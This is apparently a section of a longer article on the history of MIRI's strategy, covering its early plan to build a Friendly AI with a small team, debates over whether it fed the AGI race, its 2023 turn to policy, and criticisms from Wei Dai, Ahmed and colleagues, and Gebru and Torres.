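In 2011 Shulman predicted that a well-run Friendly AI team would demand very high standards of proof and abandon any design it could not show to be safe. Habryka thought events had confirmed this, because MIRI gave up its confidential research when it wasn't working. MIRI quotes Soares's judgement in 2020 that the research it began in 2017 had "largely failed". But MIRI never got far enough to have to decide whether to abandon an approach that seemed to work but might contain a hidden flaw, which is harder than abandoning one that doesn't work.

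### Whether the plan encouraged the race

According to an article Wei Dai cited, Legg first heard of AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and Yudkowsky later introduced him to Thiel. Byrnes replied that these were effects of publicity, not of the plan to build a Friendly AI, and that SIAI could have given talks without trying to build an AI, or the reverse. He guessed that Hassabis had expected MIRI to fail and had not seen it as a competitor.

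The earlier records mostly support Byrnes. Legg thought in 2008 that Yudkowsky was unlikely to build AGI first, and in their published emails the OpenAI founders often worried about Google and DeepMind, not MIRI. SIAI may still have spread the idea that a careful group should build AGI before a careless one. But Altman could easily have reached that conclusion himself, and he did not tell Musk where he got it.

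*What just happened a retrospective of AI alignment*, by the researcher Richard Ngo, prompted a similar argument about the whole field. Ngo complained that people working on alignment had meant to advance safety faster than capabilities but had done the opposite. A commenter replied that capabilities were easier to advance and that drawing attention to AGI will always cause some people to race towards it, so there may have been no better option. Ngo credited MIRI with a plan that could fail without doing much harm, because its first step was theory.

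Another commenter quoted Yudkowsky as saying in an interview, "I did my crying in 2015". The commenter took him to mean that he had realised, presumably after OpenAI was founded, that superintelligence would arrive before anyone could make it safe. If that reading is right, a well-funded new developer changed his expectations eight years before MIRI made policy its priority.

### MIRI's history of itself

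MIRI wrote in January 2024 that its founders had wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky decided this assumption was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. It concentrated on building communities from about 2006 to 2012, on theory from 2013, and on engineering-heavy research from 2017 to 2020. In 2023 it turned to policy and communication.

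Early documents complicate this history. In 2000 Yudkowsky was hurrying partly because he feared nanotechnology, and his long work on dangerous AI dates from 2001, not 2003. MIRI also left out its hope of building a Friendly AI itself, which Yudkowsky described in the video and staff mentioned to Karnofsky in 2011. MIRI now asks governments to stop everyone from building superintelligence, so it has little reason to draw attention to that hope, though any short history has to omit a lot.

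MIRI described its turn to policy within about a year of making it, so memory had less time to distort the reasons. Until shortly before then, it had placed more hope in a technical solution because an international agreement seemed so obviously hard to enforce. Then its staff lost confidence that anyone would find a technical solution in time, while the public and policymakers reacted to warnings more sensibly than the staff had expected. Yudkowsky's article was *Time*'s most visited page for a week. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened a forum in the US Senate by asking people for their estimates of the probability of doom.

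Neither of these reasons concerns who will build AGI. The success of GPT-4 did lead some of MIRI's staff to think it more plausible that people could build a world-destroying AGI with few or no new algorithms. This made the existing companies more likely to be the ones to build AGI, but MIRI presented it as a reason to be more pessimistic, not as a reason to regulate companies in particular.

Lisa Thiergart of MIRI disagreed with the new priorities in a footnote, expecting to achieve more by influencing decision-makers at the laboratories than by hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. Rules for frontier developers have since taken effect in California and the European Union, but they fall far short of the halt that MIRI wants.

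### Other reasons for planning around a small team

During a 2013 argument about MIRI's chances, Yudkowsky explained the choice of plan by saying that he tried to attack the hardest part of the problem and looked for a course of action that "doesn't rely on someone else performing a miracle". SIAI also had a financial reason to prefer a cheap plan, since it could hardly have afforded an expensive one.

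Shulman asked Yudkowsky whether he would rather have ten clever people working on Friendly AI for twenty years from 1960, or a billion dollars, a large movement and several kinds of research starting in 1990. Yudkowsky replied that he would rather have both. By 2024 MIRI was spending about thirteen times as much as SIAI had in 2011, yet it did not attribute its changes of strategy to money. A lack of money better explains the small scale of the early plan than the decision to build an AI.

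Low expectations of government explain MIRI's neglect of regulation better than the assumption that a small team would build AGI. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and OpenAI started in 2015, but MIRI made policy its priority only in 2023. If it had neglected regulation because it expected an unknown team to build AGI, it had good reason to reconsider about eight years earlier. In 2023, it changed its view of how policymakers would respond. A fixed political dislike of government explains less, because MIRI now asks governments to do a great deal.

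The reasons Grace collected in 2022 suggest that people outside MIRI also neglected regulation while expecting well-known companies to build AGI. The dates are weaker evidence against someone who expected small teams to follow soon after the first company, as Yudkowsky did in 2022.

Wei Dai's explanation is that Yudkowsky overrated himself. He pointed to Yudkowsky's confidence in his own theory of metaethics and to three successive strategies that Wei Dai considered seriously wrong: speeding up AGI, building a Friendly AI with broad power, and building a limited AI for a pivotal act. Another participant replied that people can work seriously on only one or two things at a time, so years of work on a plan don't prove great confidence in it. Yudkowsky's remark about switching jobs supports this. Overconfidence could explain why SIAI trusted its own team, but not why it thought any small team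 could build AGI.

Wei Dai's reputation is also at stake, because he gains credit if his warnings were right. But he has admitted that he may not have argued hard enough, partly because he benefited from a community that took his ideas about decision theory seriously.

The AI methods of the time are a simpler explanation for the belief in small teams. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky described AGI conferences in 2008 where people expected a speaker to have some code, or at least a start-up that would write code once it had funding. People who attended such conferences would naturally picture AGI as the work of a few programmers.

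*Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, by henryaj, quotes an account of Amodei's time at OpenAI after it had built the language model GPT-2. Amodei wanted to train the next model on all ten thousand chips of a new supercomputer, and many of OpenAI's researchers doubted that this would work. Since even experts at a leading laboratory doubted the value of scale, it is not surprising that a small charity failed to foresee it more than ten years earlier.

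### Scholars outside the field

In *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied the community's web forums, career advice, forecasts, research and prize competitions. They argued that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other, and that its moral convictions and factual claims are closely linked. This could help explain how an assumption lasted for years without enough scrutiny. Wei Dai made a related complaint from inside the community, asking why people whose job was to think about strategy had not tried to talk MIRI out of its plan.

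Critics found it easier to get a hearing in the AI safety community than to change its strategy. Hibbard raised his objections on the community's mailing list, and MIRI published Hanson's as a book. Wei Dai and Karnofsky argued directly with the community's leaders.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how safety research has increasingly moved from universities to AI companies and non-profits, which have more resources and can work faster. This makes it harder to get the slow, public review by independent experts that Wei Dai thought a safe design would need. Large developers can employ many more reviewers than SIAI could, but they choose whom to employ and what to show them.

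In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres traced the wish to build AGI to twentieth-century eugenics, through movements such as transhumanism and longtermism. They argued that the language of safety helps developers avoid accountability while power becomes more concentrated. Wei Dai's alternative is open to part of this criticism because it involved selecting embryos. One participant in the 2025 discussion called it eugenics.

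A belief can have disreputable origins and still be true, and shared origins don't explain why people choose different strategies. In 2000, for example, Yudkowsky wanted to hurry towards superintelligence. He now wants governments to prevent it, though he still hopes to enhance human intelligence.

Gebru and Torres also argued, on grounds that don't depend on this history, that nobody can properly test a system as vaguely defined as AGI, and that researchers should build systems for specific tasks instead. If they are right, hiring thousands more engineers would not be enough to make an AGI project safe.
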